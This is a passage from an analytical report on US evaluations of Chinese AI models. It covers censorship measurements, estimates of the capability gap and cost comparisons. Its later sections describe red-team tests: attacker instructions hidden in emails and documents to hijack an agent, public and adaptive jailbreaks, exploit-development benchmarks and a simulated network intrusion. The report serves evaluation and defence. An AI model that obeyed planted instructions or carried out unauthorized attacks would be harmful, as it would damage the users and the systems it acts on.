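### Refusal, omission and endorsement

A model can withhold information from a user without repeating a slogan. In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (PNAS Nexus, 2026), Pan and Xu measured refusals, answer length and accuracy. They asked four Chinese models and five others 145 questions, 100 times each. The questions were based on events that Chinese censors had suppressed on social media, Human Rights Watch reports, and Wikipedia pages that the Chinese government had blocked individually.

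When asked in Chinese, DeepSeek refused to answer about 36% of the time and BaiChuan, a Chinese model from 2023, about 60%. GPT-4o never refused. A refusal at least alerts the user that something is missing. One Chinese model gave no such warning when it answered a question about internet censorship. It wrote that the government manages the internet according to law and left out the blocking system known as the Great Firewall. Another Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons. About 22% of DeepSeek's answers were completely inaccurate, compared with 6–10% for the non-Chinese models.

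CAISI's score would count the sentence about lawful management if that claim was on its list. It would probably not count the invented scientist, because the party does not claim that Liu was Japanese. It would also not count an omission that the Estonian Foreign Intelligence Service (2026) documented. When asked whether Estonia's foreign ministry had ever criticized China, DeepSeek wrote about mutually beneficial relations and mentioned no criticism, while Western systems gave recent examples.

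Researchers handle refusals in incompatible ways. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* excludes them from its propaganda scale. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) uses a five-point scale of alignment with the Chinese government and scores a refusal to discuss the 1989 Tiananmen killings as a three, the midpoint. A model that refuses to answer could therefore appear neutral in one study and moderately aligned with the government in another.

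The choice matters less for models that seldom refuse, which have become common. *How pro-China are Chinese models?* (Ozerov, 2026), a study for the testing company Vals AI, tested Chinese, American and other models on hundreds of sensitive questions. DeepSeek's latest model often refused, but other recent Chinese models rarely did and often endorsed official positions instead. *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (2026) describes the same shift in models that interpret images. Counting endorsed talking points suits these newer models better than counting refusals.

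Ozerov's findings are mixed. When asked whether China violates human rights, Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Flash said yes and cited documentation by the United Nations and others. Some non-Chinese models occasionally repeated party narratives. Chinese models generally favored Beijing less when they ran as coding agents. Some models, including American ones, gave answers more favorable to China when told they were working for a company in China.

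Sources also disagree about the trend. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, assessed seven Chinese developers and describes their models' ideological alignment with the party as deepening (CNAS, 2026). In Ozerov's ranking, however, R1, from January 2025, has the strongest pro-China lean, ahead of every newer Chinese model. The two claims could both be true if developers have trained newer models to slant more kinds of answers, but more mildly.

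### Where the language gap appears

Kimi scored much lower in English than in Chinese, but not every test of Chinese models has found such a gap. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, tested five Chinese models on ten false claims from pro-China and state media and found that they behaved almost identically in English and Mandarin. In *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), which asks ten questions about Taiwan's sovereignty, R1 failed all ten in both languages.

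Other results are closer to CAISI's. Ozerov found that most models gave answers more favorable to China in Chinese than in English, and that the difference was much larger for Chinese models. Pan and Xu also found more refusals in Chinese, but the gap between languages was smaller than the gap between Chinese and non-Chinese models.

The choice of questions may explain much of this. A test made up of Taiwan questions or active disinformation covers subjects on which Chinese developers have the most reason to enforce the official position in every language. CAISI's broader set probably includes less sensitive subjects, on which a developer may enforce that position only in Chinese.

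CAISI's questions were also limited to China, so they could not detect party messaging in answers about other countries. *Chinese LLMs and the Spillover Effects of Political Alignment*, from the Central European Institute of Asian Studies (CEIAS), asked about human rights, opposition and minorities outside China. Kimi switched to Chinese Communist Party messaging in about a third of its answers on sensitive topics and DeepSeek in about a quarter, sometimes without mentioning the country in the question.

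### What a downloaded copy keeps

CAISI ran DeepSeek's weights itself, so the slant it measured came from the weights and not from a filter on DeepSeek's servers. A developer's own service can add further censorship. *InfoOps Bench* (2026), which tests whether models will help with influence campaigns, gave Kimi K3 a set of 200 prompts based on factually grounded claims critical of China. Moonshot's API blocked 55 of them before the model could answer. Pan and Xu also used APIs, so their refusal rates may include prompts blocked this way.

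*Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) compared R1 with mostly Western models on 100 China-sensitive questions. It found that DeepSeek's release diverged from those models, but the version hosted by Amazon did not. This suggests that the weights don't completely determine a model's politics.

Developers can retrain a downloaded copy to reduce its pro-Beijing slant, but results vary. The Swedish Psychological Defence Agency's *Guided Intelligence* found that companies building on Chinese models struggled to remove the slant. But *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* (Albergotti, 2026) compares answers from a DeepSeek model and a model distilled from it. The DeepSeek model's answer was that there was no evidence of Uyghur detention camps, while the distilled model's answer was that the evidence showed the state had held Uyghurs in "internment-type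 facilities". Ozerov found that some retrained versions of Alibaba's Qwen models leaned less toward Beijing, although the original slant could still resurface. A company that retrains a Chinese model therefore has to test whether the slant remains.

### A government grading a rival's political speech

Hartford's complaint that the evaluation was politics rather than science is stronger for censorship than for hacking or programming. A program either passes its tests or fails them, but an official has to decide what is true before calling a narrative "inaccurate and misleading". The US government is a party to the dispute on some of these subjects. Who should govern Taiwan is not a question of fact, unlike the number of people killed at Tiananmen, which is one even if the answer is uncertain.

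A model's score depends heavily on the standard used. *Adversarial Alignment* (2026), a Chinese test, grades answers on sovereignty, human rights, religion, politics and ethnicity by "the mainstream ideology and values in China". It gives the lowest mark to an answer that does not represent the Chinese position, so a model that did well on this test would do badly on CAISI's. Ozerov states the standard more openly than CAISI does, counting an answer as pro-China if, among other things, it presents the Chinese government favorably from a Western liberal-democratic point of view.

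The reply to the objection is that Chinese law requires the behavior. Pan and Xu describe China's 2023 interim rules on generative AI. Article 4 requires AI services to uphold "core socialist values" and prohibits content that harms the nation's image or undermines national unity. Article 17 requires services that could shape public opinion to pass a security assessment before release. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, audits how models respond to politically sensitive questions. When Reuters asked the Chinese embassy about the American tests, a spokesperson did not address the memo and said that China was building a system of AI governance with "distinct national characteristics".

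The gap is also hard to attribute to how Americans chose the questions, since Pan and Xu took many of theirs from material that Chinese authorities had suppressed. The difference between Chinese and other models shrank considerably on 30 less sensitive topics, which counts against the explanation that Chinese models are simply weaker or more cautious in general. ChatGLM, released before the 2023 rules took effect, refused only 10% of questions in Chinese, a much lower rate than those of the three later Chinese models. Pan and Xu do not claim to have proved that the rules caused this difference, and they note that ChatGLM's academic origins might explain its low rate.

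The law and the independent tests support CAISI's finding that Chinese models follow the party line more often than American ones. They give less support to its claim that everything on its list is inaccurate. CAISI could have avoided that problem by reporting disputed political positions separately from false statements of fact.

### No censorship results after Kimi K2 Thinking

CAISI's next two evaluations, of DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, did not cover censorship. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) gives no reason for leaving it out.

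*InfoOps Bench* found that DeepSeek's V4 models still showed this behavior. V4 Pro's compliance rate was 55 percentage points lower for claims critical of China than for harmless ones, and V4 Flash complied with 96% of the harmless requests but 18% of the China-critical ones. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 complied more often with the China-critical requests (83%) than with the harmless ones (70%).

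## DeepSeek V4 Pro and the estimate of an eight-month gap

DeepSeek released V4 Pro on April 24, 2026. One week later, CAISI published an evaluation that covered only capability and cost. CAISI called V4 Pro the most capable PRC model it had tested and estimated that a US model had reached the same level about eight months earlier. DeepSeek itself wrote that V4 Pro trailed the best American models, so the dispute is over the length of the gap, which is much less certain than its existence. Other estimates from the same year, made with different tests, range from about two months to ten.

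### Nine benchmarks in five subjects

CAISI kept five benchmarks from its earlier evaluations: SWE-bench Verified for programming, GPQA for science, and SMT, OTIS-AIME and PUMaC for competition mathematics. It added four harder or less familiar tests:

- CTF-Archive-Diamond has 285 difficult puzzles from a hacking course at Arizona State University.
- PortBench, which CAISI built and keeps private, asks a model to rewrite a command-line program in a different programming language.
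- FrontierScience, from OpenAI, has science olympiad problems and open-ended research problems at PhD level.
- ARC-AGI-2, from the nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation, tests abstract reasoning.

PortBench and ARC-AGI-2 were the two held-out benchmarks. CAISI used the "semi-private" part of ARC-AGI-2, which a limited number of outside organizations may have seen. The scores are percentages of tasks solved. The last row combines them into a single number, using a method explained below.

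| Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking) | 71 | 46 | 32 | 32 |
| SWE-bench Verified (programming) | 81 | 79 | 73 | 74 |
| PortBench (programming, held-out) | 78 | 60 | 41 | 44 |
| FrontierScience (science) | 79 | 72 | 74 | 74 |
| GPQA (science) | 96 | 91 | 87 | 90 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract reasoning, held-out) | 79 | 63 | no score | 46 |
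| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 100 | 92 | 90 | 97 |
| PUMaC 2024 (mathematics) | 96 | 95 | 93 | 96 |
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | 99 | 94 | 92 | 96 |
| Combined score | 1260 ± 28 | 999 ± 27 | 749 ± 46 | 800 ± 28 |

V4 Pro trailed GPT-5.5 by 33 to 39 percentage points on three benchmarks and by no more than seven points on the other six. The largest gap, in hacking, is the least certain, because CAISI gave V4 Pro only some of the CTF-Archive tasks and estimated the full score statistically. Against Anthropic's Opus 4.6, V4 Pro was about level in science and mathematics and clearly behind in hacking, programming and abstract reasoning.

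CAISI ran V4 Pro on rented cloud hardware with the settings DeepSeek recommends. It checked its installation by reproducing DeepSeek's published GPQA score. GPQA is a multiple-choice test, so this check would reveal a faulty installation but not a scaffold that suited V4 Pro badly on the agent tasks, where the model did worst.

### How CAISI combines the scores

CAISI compared the models by adapting item response theory, which psychologists developed for exams. The method estimates each student's ability and each question's difficulty together, from the record of who answered what correctly. Here the students are 35 AI models and the questions are the tasks in 16 benchmarks, including older ones that CAISI no longer reports separately. A simple average of the nine percentages would treat a point on an easy test like a point on a hard one, and it would not work for models that had taken different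 tests.

CAISI used the simplest version, the one-parameter logistic model. Each model i has an ability θi and each task j has a difficulty δj. The probability that the model solves the task is

p = σ(θi − δj), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

When ability equals difficulty, x is zero and the probability is 50%. The probability approaches 100% as ability rises above difficulty and 0% as ability falls below it. A computer searches for the abilities and difficulties that best fit the recorded successes and failures. CAISI gave each of the five subjects equal weight, and each benchmark equal weight within its subject. Abstract reasoning, for which it published only the ARC-AGI-2 score, therefore counted as much as all the mathematics tests together.

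The formula is easier to use with odds, the probability of success divided by the probability of failure. Under this model, the odds of solving a task are e^(θi − δj). If two models attempt the same task, the difficulty cancels out, and the ratio of their odds depends only on the difference in their abilities. CAISI reports ability on a scale like the Elo ratings of chess players, on which 400 points mean ten times the odds. One unit of θ is then 400 / ln 10, or about 174 points, and the ratio of two models' odds is

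10^(difference in points / 400).

GPT-5.5 scored 1260 and V4 Pro 800. The 460-point difference means that GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task are 10^(460/400), or about 14, times V4 Pro's. If V4 Pro solves a task half the time, GPT-5.5 solves it about 93% of the time. On a harder task that V4 Pro solves 10% of the time, GPT-5.5's success rate is about 61%. On an easier one that V4 Pro solves 90% of the time, it is about 99%, a difference a user would hardly notice.

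A fourteenfold difference in odds can produce a lead of only a few points on some benchmarks because most of the tasks are too easy or too hard to show much of the difference in ability. For example, if V4 Pro solved half the tasks on a benchmark 95% of the time and the other half 2% of the time, it would score 48.5%. With 14 times the odds on every task, GPT-5.5 would score about 61%.

The one-parameter model assumes that a single number describes a model's ability in every subject and that all tasks separate strong models from weak ones equally well. The first assumption fits V4 Pro poorly. Its combined score is 199 points below that of Opus 4.6, which should give Opus about three times V4 Pro's odds of solving any given task, yet V4 Pro did at least as well as Opus on FrontierScience and all three mathematics tests. The research group Epoch AI also starts from item response theory in its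 Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), as described in its *Methodology*, but relaxes the second assumption. As scaling01 (2026) explains in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the ECI gives each benchmark both a difficulty and a slope, which represents how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with ability.

### From points to months

Scores measure ability, so estimating a lag in months takes a second calculation. One method is to find the earliest US model with about the same score and count the months since its release. CAISI judged that V4 Pro performed similarly to GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier. The other method is to draw a trend line through the scores of successive leading models from each country and measure the horizontal distance between the lines. CAISI also did this and got roughly eight months.

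If GPT-5.5 lay exactly on the US trend line and V4 Pro was eight months behind, the 460-point gap between them would mean that the line rises by about 58 points a month. The statistical error of 28 points in V4 Pro's score would then change the estimated lag by only about half a month. An error in the slope matters more. The same gap would mean a lag of about ten months if the line rose by 45 points a month, and about six months if it rose by 75. The US frontier does not rise steadily. Opus 4.6, from February 2026, and GPT-5.5, from April, are 261 points apart.

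CAISI published error margins for the scores but not for the eight-month gap. In its July assessment of GLM-5.2, CAISI described how it handles uncertainty in the trend lines. It fits a straight line to the frontier models from OpenAI's o1 onward, counting a model as frontier only if it beat every earlier model from its country. It then shades a band around the line, and a straight line that leaves the band at any point is implausible at the 95% confidence level. The band accounts for scatter around the trend, but not for the possibility that different benchmarks would have produced a different trend.

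The GLM-5.2 results suggest that this second kind of uncertainty is large. GLM-5.2 scored within about two points of V4 Pro on seven of their eight shared benchmarks and seven points higher on the eighth, CTF-Archive. Yet CAISI matched GLM-5.2 with GPT-5.2, from December 2025, rather than with GPT-5. That puts GLM-5.2 about six months behind at its release in June 2026. CAISI had also changed the tests, adding a hacking benchmark and dropping abstract reasoning, one of V4 Pro's weakest areas. Some of the apparent two-month improvement may therefore come from the change of tests rather than from better Chinese models.

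Epoch AI's figures also show that ECI points do not convert to months at a fixed rate. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of eight points, or four months, between January and May 2026. GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 also differed by eight points, but they came out about eight months apart. Epoch AI measured an average rise of 14 points a year since the first reasoning models in September 2024. At that rate, a rise of eight points would take almost seven months.

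All these lags measure how long ago the leader was at the follower's current level. The time the follower will need to reach the leader's current level can be longer. *US vs China frontier model Elo over time* (tomwong001), which describes a chart like CAISI's, gives R1 a score of about 150 in January 2025. Based on that score, the Chinese frontier would have risen by about 43 points a month up to V4 Pro, and at that rate a Chinese model would need almost 11 more months to reach GPT-5.5's score.

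### Two months, three to six, or eight

CAISI interpreted the benchmark scores in DeepSeek's technical report as showing that V4 Pro was about as capable as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were two months old. DeepSeek's own conclusion was more modest. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) puts the model marginally below GPT-5.4 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro in reasoning and suggests that it trails the frontier "by approximately 3 to 6 months". In DeepSeek's internal test of agent tasks, V4 Pro approached Opus 4.5, an older model than Opus 4.6. DeepSeek's estimate of the gap was therefore closer to CAISI's eight months than the two-month figure implies.

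The remaining difference comes mainly from the choice of tests. CAISI compared the benchmarks in DeepSeek's report with ones DeepSeek had not used, and V4 Pro did worse on several of the unused ones, especially ARC-AGI-2, PortBench and CTF-Archive. A developer that reports its own results can choose benchmarks that favor its model, and it may have trained on the public ones or on similar tasks.

Independent evidence supports this explanation. *How far behind are open models*, a study on the forum LessWrong, measured the time between the first closed model and the first open-weight model to pass a given score on each of 17 benchmarks, eight of them private. The lag was roughly four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten on private ones. From mid-2024 onward, the results were nearly the same when the comparison included only Chinese open-weight models. CAISI's estimate of eight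 months is at the lower end of the range for private benchmarks, even though most of CAISI's tests were public.

Two weaknesses in the study would exaggerate the lag. Testers often run open-weight models on other companies' servers to keep private questions from the developer, and those servers sometimes run the models badly. OpenAI also had access to part of FrontierMath, one of the private benchmarks.

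The tests on which V4 Pro did well also differ from those on which it did badly in ways other than secrecy. Every model in the table scored 90% or more on the mathematics benchmarks, so these could hardly have shown a large gap even if one existed. CTF-Archive is a public benchmark, according to CAISI, but V4 Pro solved less than half as many of its tasks as GPT-5.5. Familiarity with public tests and a real weakness on harder agent tasks probably both contributed to V4 Pro's uneven results.

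A poor score on a held-out test does not necessarily mean a long lag. A commenter on *How far behind are open models* compared V4 Pro's 46% on ARC-AGI-2 with the scores of earlier American models. The closest were Gemini 3 Pro, its Deep Think version and Opus 4.5, all from November 2025, which would make the lag about five months. An author of the study agreed with the comparison, though CAISI's set-up differs from the ARC Prize Foundation's. The commenter also noted that CAISI's scores for Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 were about six points below the foundation's official ones, so CAISI does not seem to have inflated the American results on this test.

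### Objections to CAISI's benchmarks

Much of the criticism came from the technology press and online forums. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* warned that CAISI "likely has its own political agenda". It contrasted CAISI's chart, which it took to show a widening gap, with Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, on which the gap had stayed fairly constant. In the Hacker News discussion *Chinese AI models are ~8 months behind and falling further behind*, a commenter thought the results suggested that DeepSeek had tuned V4 Pro for public benchmarks, but added that a less charitable reader could say American models did best on "benchmarks that only the US government can run". An evaluator who overlooks bugs more readily for some models than for others could bias the results, and a Chinese evaluator might reach the opposite conclusion. Eric Hartford had made a similar complaint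 about the private tests in CAISI's 2025 report.

CAISI had addressed part of this objection in the evaluation itself, writing that it had committed to its overall set of benchmarks in advance and had not chosen them based on results. But an evaluator that has tested earlier Chinese models already knows where they tend to be weak, so committing in advance does not guarantee a neutral choice of subject areas. It also doesn't let outsiders check the scores. CAISI promised a detailed description of PortBench, but its GLM-5.2 assessment two months later had only a short summary.

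The complaint about secret tests applies fully only to PortBench. The ARC Prize Foundation controls ARC-AGI-2 and runs it on models from many developers, and anyone can attempt the CTF-Archive puzzles. Without PortBench, V4 Pro would still have trailed GPT-5.5 by 33 points in abstract reasoning and 39 in hacking.

The Decoder's objection about the trend is weaker. CAISI writes only that the US tends to lead by roughly eight months, not that the gap is widening, and tomwong001 likewise describes the two lines as rising at similar rates. *How far behind are open models*, a study from outside government, did find that the gap had grown on both public and private benchmarks since R1 came out in January 2025.

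The length of the lag is more open to challenge. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, by yaroslavvb, used the Artificial Analysis index and put V4 Pro only 2.2 months behind, level with Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6. That was the smallest gap on record between open-weight and closed models. But this index is not a neutral standard either. According to scaling01, agent tasks and short programming problems make up 58% of it, and it does not account for the difficulty of each benchmark. scaling01 considers it a good guide to everyday usefulness but a poor guide to general ability.

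The eight-month gap was close to the historical average. Epoch AI calculated that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14. Chris McGuire, a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, a foreign policy think tank, also put the American lead at about seven months in its *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026), published before CAISI's evaluation. McGuire, who favors tighter export controls, saw the figure as evidence that the controls were working.

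### A cheaper model than its American counterpart

CAISI found that V4 Pro cost less than GPT-5.4 mini, which had a similar combined score, on five of seven benchmarks. This reversed its 2025 cost finding, which went against DeepSeek. The prices CAISI used help explain why the cost comparison varied so much between tasks.

| Price per million tokens | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|
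| New input | $1.74 | $0.75 |
| Repeated input | $0.0145 | $0.075 |
| Output | $3.48 | $4.50 |

Repeated input is text that the developer's servers have recently processed and stored. Agents reread their earlier work at every step, so most of their input is repeated. A task that uses 100,000 tokens of new input, two million of repeated input and 50,000 of output would cost about 38 cents with V4 Pro and 45 cents with GPT-5.4 mini. For a short summary of a 100,000-token document, where almost all the tokens are new input, V4 Pro would cost more than twice as much as GPT-5.4 mini.

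The comparison left out both held-out benchmarks. CAISI's cost method could not yet handle PortBench's scoring, and technical problems had spoiled GPT-5.4 mini's run on ARC-AGI-2. McGuire objected that V4 Pro's low price was irrelevant for the time being because DeepSeek had admitted it lacked the chips to serve the model to most customers. Other companies could still download the weights and host the model themselves.

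This result counts against the broader charge that CAISI published only what suited American companies, because an agency that wanted only to discredit DeepSeek would have had little reason to publish it. It does not show that CAISI's choice of capability tests was neutral.

### The lag in late 2026

The official estimate soon looked out of date. When Moonshot announced Kimi K3 in July 2026, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that the model had beaten Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in tests of front-end coding (building web pages). Until then, American officials had been reassured by estimates of six to 12 months. scaling01 found that K3 was still behind overall, by 4.4 to 5.3 months based on its preliminary ECI score, or 6.1 months by trend lines. The error margin on that score was 4.3 points wide, or nearly four months' progress at Epoch AI's average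 rate. UK AISI and CAISI tested only K3's hacking ability and gave no estimate of its overall lag.

The newest estimate is for Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights Moonshot released on November 4. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) used Artificial Analysis's Progress Index, which is designed for comparisons over time. K3.1 Pro scored 337, a level Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days before the weights came out. By December 3 the lag had grown to 93 days because no better open-weight model had come out. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

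| Model | Source and measure | Estimated lag |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (April 2026) | CAISI | about 8 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | *DeepSeek-V4*, the developer's own estimate | 3 to 6 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | yaroslavvb, Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | 2.2 months |
| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | CAISI, match with GPT-5.2 | about 6 months |
| GLM-5.2 | yaroslavvb, Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | 3.4 months |
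| Kimi K3 (July 2026) | scaling01, ECI | 4.4 to 5.3 months |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (weights November 2026) | Raschka, Artificial Analysis Progress Index, on December 3 | 3 months |

The estimates in the table use different measures, so they do not show a steady decline from eight months to three. Those based on Artificial Analysis's indexes are consistently shorter than the others. *How far behind are open models* found nearly twice the lag on private benchmarks as on public ones. If that still holds, K3.1 Pro's three-month lag could be about six months on private benchmarks. That would fit some narrower results from the autumn in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, which lists a lag of about seven months in visual reasoning, measured with photographs of furniture assembly, and a similar lag in hacking.

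Still, K3.1 Pro's result shows faster progress than some forecasts from earlier in the year had suggested. It outscored every closed model available before September, including GPT-5.5, about six months after GPT-5.5 came out. The trend in CAISI's scores had implied a lag of almost 11 months, although those scores use a different scale.

The gap can also change within weeks. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reported that K3.1 Pro scored 55 on the Intelligence Index when it reached Moonshot's API in October, behind only Claude Opus 5.5 at 58. By early December, *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (EconoTimes, 2026) put it 11 to 12 points behind the top closed models. Anthropic and OpenAI had released stronger models by then, but Artificial Analysis also changes the index's tests from time to time, so the two gaps may not be comparable. *Beijing’s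 AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) raised the possibility of a nine-month lag, citing export controls and a crackdown on distillation among the causes.

China Daily, a Chinese state newspaper, put the gap at around 3%, the lowest on record, in *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026). Such a percentage cannot be converted into months and can make a real difference look trivial. In March 2026, Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) listed Anthropic at 1,503 and Alibaba at 1,449 on Arena, a site where people vote between two models' answers. The 54-point difference means that voters would prefer Anthropic's model about 58% of the time. It is under 4% of either score, but that percentage depends on the Elo scale's arbitrary zero point.

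All these comparisons use public release dates. scaling01 notes that Anthropic's staff had access to Mythos Preview, a model stronger than any then on sale, from February 24, 2026, six weeks before its limited release. If American companies hold their models back for longer than Chinese companies do, the lag between the two countries' best internal models is greater than the lag between their public models.

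## GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3: reports on hacking ability and safeguards

From July 2026, CAISI's reports on PRC models focused mainly on the harm the models could do to other people's computers. CAISI assessed Z.ai's GLM-5.2 early that month, Moonshot's Kimi K3 two weeks later with UK AISI, and Z.ai's GLM-5.3 in September. Over those ten weeks, the best score by an open-weight model on a test of exploit development (writing programs that take advantage of software flaws) more than doubled. Training the models to refuse such work did little to prevent it.

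### GLM-5.2: hard to hijack, willing to write exploits

CAISI completed the GLM-5.2 assessment on July 8, the date on the report's cover, and published it on July 17. CAISI was still editing the report that day, since the text quotes Z.ai's stock market value as of July 17. The main finding was that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model when it was released in June. That finding was about to go out of date, because Moonshot had launched Kimi K3 on July 16.

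GLM-5.2 did well against hijacking, which had produced some of DeepSeek's worst results in 2025. CAISI ran it as an agent in a simulated office with emails, calendars and documents, some of which contained an attacker's instructions. The test combined four malicious tasks with three places to hide the instructions. For each combination, CAISI tried 31 publicly available attacks on practice scenarios, then used the most effective one on new scenarios. None of these attacks ever succeeded against GLM-5.2.

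CAISI also ran a harder test, using software that writes new attacks for each model and keeps improving them. GLM-5.2 appeared to withstand more rounds than the other open-weight models, but fewer than the closed American ones. This test covered only one malicious task and one place to hide the attack, with five repetitions, and CAISI wrote only that GLM-5.2 was "potentially more robust" than other PRC models. Still, the result makes it hard to treat easy hijacking as a general trait of Chinese models.

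Whether GLM-5.2 refused a request depended on how openly the request stated its purpose. CAISI wrote 30 requests for help with hacking, each with a clearly malicious or unauthorized aim. GLM-5.2 refused most of them, even when CAISI added the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks, and the jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed. But it refused none of CAISI's ten exploit-development tasks, each of which allowed up to 300 messages.

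Those ten tasks had no overtly malicious framing, and security professionals do the same work to find out how serious a flaw is. Training a model to refuse all of it would make the model much less useful to defenders, so this weakness is harder to fix than a poor response to jailbreaks. OpenAI and Anthropic address it partly by restricting who can use their strongest hacking models, which is impossible once anyone can download the weights.

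GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions less often than the other PRC models, but much more often and in more detail than the American ones. CAISI scored whether the model answered and how fully, but not whether the answers were correct, so the result is evidence that GLM-5.2 has weaker refusals, not that it has dangerous knowledge.

For the security and safeguards tests, CAISI ran the American models with the filters that the public encounters, but ran GLM-5.2 without filters, as someone hosting the model would. The 2025 jailbreak comparison may have had the same imbalance, but this time CAISI described its set-up. The results compare what the public can get from each product, and can't be used to judge which developer trained its model better. They also understate the risk from GLM-5.2, because CAISI did not test a copy with the refusals removed.

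### ExploitBench and a score that changed in six days

ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University, measures how far a model can get in turning a known software flaw into a working exploit. Its 41 tasks use real flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The model receives a flawed copy of V8 and the fix, and has to build the most powerful exploit it can. The benchmark checks for 16 signs of progress. Early signs include making the program crash, and the last is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any code they choose.

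A model's score is the percentage of these signs it achieves across all the tasks. There are 656 possible points, and a model can earn many of them without completing an attack. Japan's AI Safety Institute, which has also run the benchmark, gives all 16 points for a task to any exploit that achieves arbitrary code execution.

The table gives the published scores as percentages. The joint report on Kimi K3 gives its scores in whole numbers, and the decimals come from The Decoder. The Japanese institute's results and CAISI's score for GLM-5.3 come from a Japanese news article, 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). Z.ai's figures come from eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*.

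| Model | CAISI | UK AISI and CAISI | Japanese institute | Z.ai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 21.4 | 24.4 | 21.0 | – |
| Kimi K3 | – | 32.2 | – | – |
| GLM-5.3 | about 61 | – | 52.1 | 54.4 |
| Opus 4.8 | 38.1 | – | 32.6 | – |
| GPT-5.5 | 40.7 | – | – | – |
| Mythos Preview | 57.2 | – | – | – |
| Mythos 5 | – | – | – | 78.0 |

GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% in the report CAISI published on July 17 and 24% in the joint report six days later. Neither report explains the difference, which is unlikely to be due to chance. CAISI's standard error for the first score was 0.9 points. If the second score had a similar error, the standard error of the difference would be about 1.3 points. The scores differ by about 2.6 points, roughly twice that.

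A change in test conditions is more likely. 日本時事新聞 reports that when CAISI tested GLM-5.3 in September, it gave the model three attempts at each task and counted the best one. Adopting this rule between the two July reports would have raised GLM-5.2's score, but neither report mentions it. The software around the model could also explain the difference. The Japanese institute raised GLM-5.2's score from 17.5% to 21.0% by changing a few settings.

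The discrepancy doesn't change any model's ranking, but it affects comparisons between reports. Kimi K3 led GLM-5.2 by 8 points in the joint report, but the lead would be 11 points with GLM-5.2's score from CAISI's earlier report.

### Kimi K3 in a simulated company network

UK AISI and CAISI published their joint report on July 23, 2026, four days before Moonshot's deadline for releasing Kimi K3's weights. They found Kimi K3 well below the strongest American models at developing exploits. It scored 32% on ExploitBench, while the American models averaged 76%. Kimi K3 did not achieve arbitrary code execution in any of the 41 tasks, while the American models achieved it in 20 on average. If the institutes used the Japanese scoring rule, those 20 tasks would account for about 49 of the American models' 76 points.

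The second test, "The Last Ones", simulates an attack on a company network with about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. The model starts with access to the network and can use up to 100 million tokens per attempt. Over ten attempts, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models.

Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. In the other nine, it averaged about 15 steps, well short of the full attack. The two most reliable closed models succeeded in six and seven of their ten attempts. A one-in-ten success rate could still be enough for an attacker who can keep trying, although failed attempts against a real company might alert its security staff.

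The simulated network is also easier to attack than many real ones. Its builders included a route to the goal, nobody defends it, and there is no penalty for setting off alarms. The institutes concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, poorly defended company systems on its own if someone directed it to and gave it initial access.

Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this work. The institutes tested the American models with their outside filters off to measure their full ability, but the public versions have those filters on. The report therefore compares the models' skills, not what an attacker can easily obtain. An attacker would have to get past the developers' safeguards to use the American models' full hacking ability, while anyone with enough hardware could use Kimi K3's once Moonshot released the weights. Moonshot released them under what TechInformed describes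 as a custom license, but a license is unlikely to deter someone already planning a crime.

### GLM-5.3 and Z.ai's two-week delay

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on August 14, 2026, but did not release the weights immediately. In Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), the company said it was giving access only to selected security partners, in controlled environments. It planned to release the weights two weeks later, after safety evaluations. *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) reports that a researcher at Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety consultancy, knew of no earlier case in which a Chinese laboratory had publicly cited safety as its reason for delaying weights.

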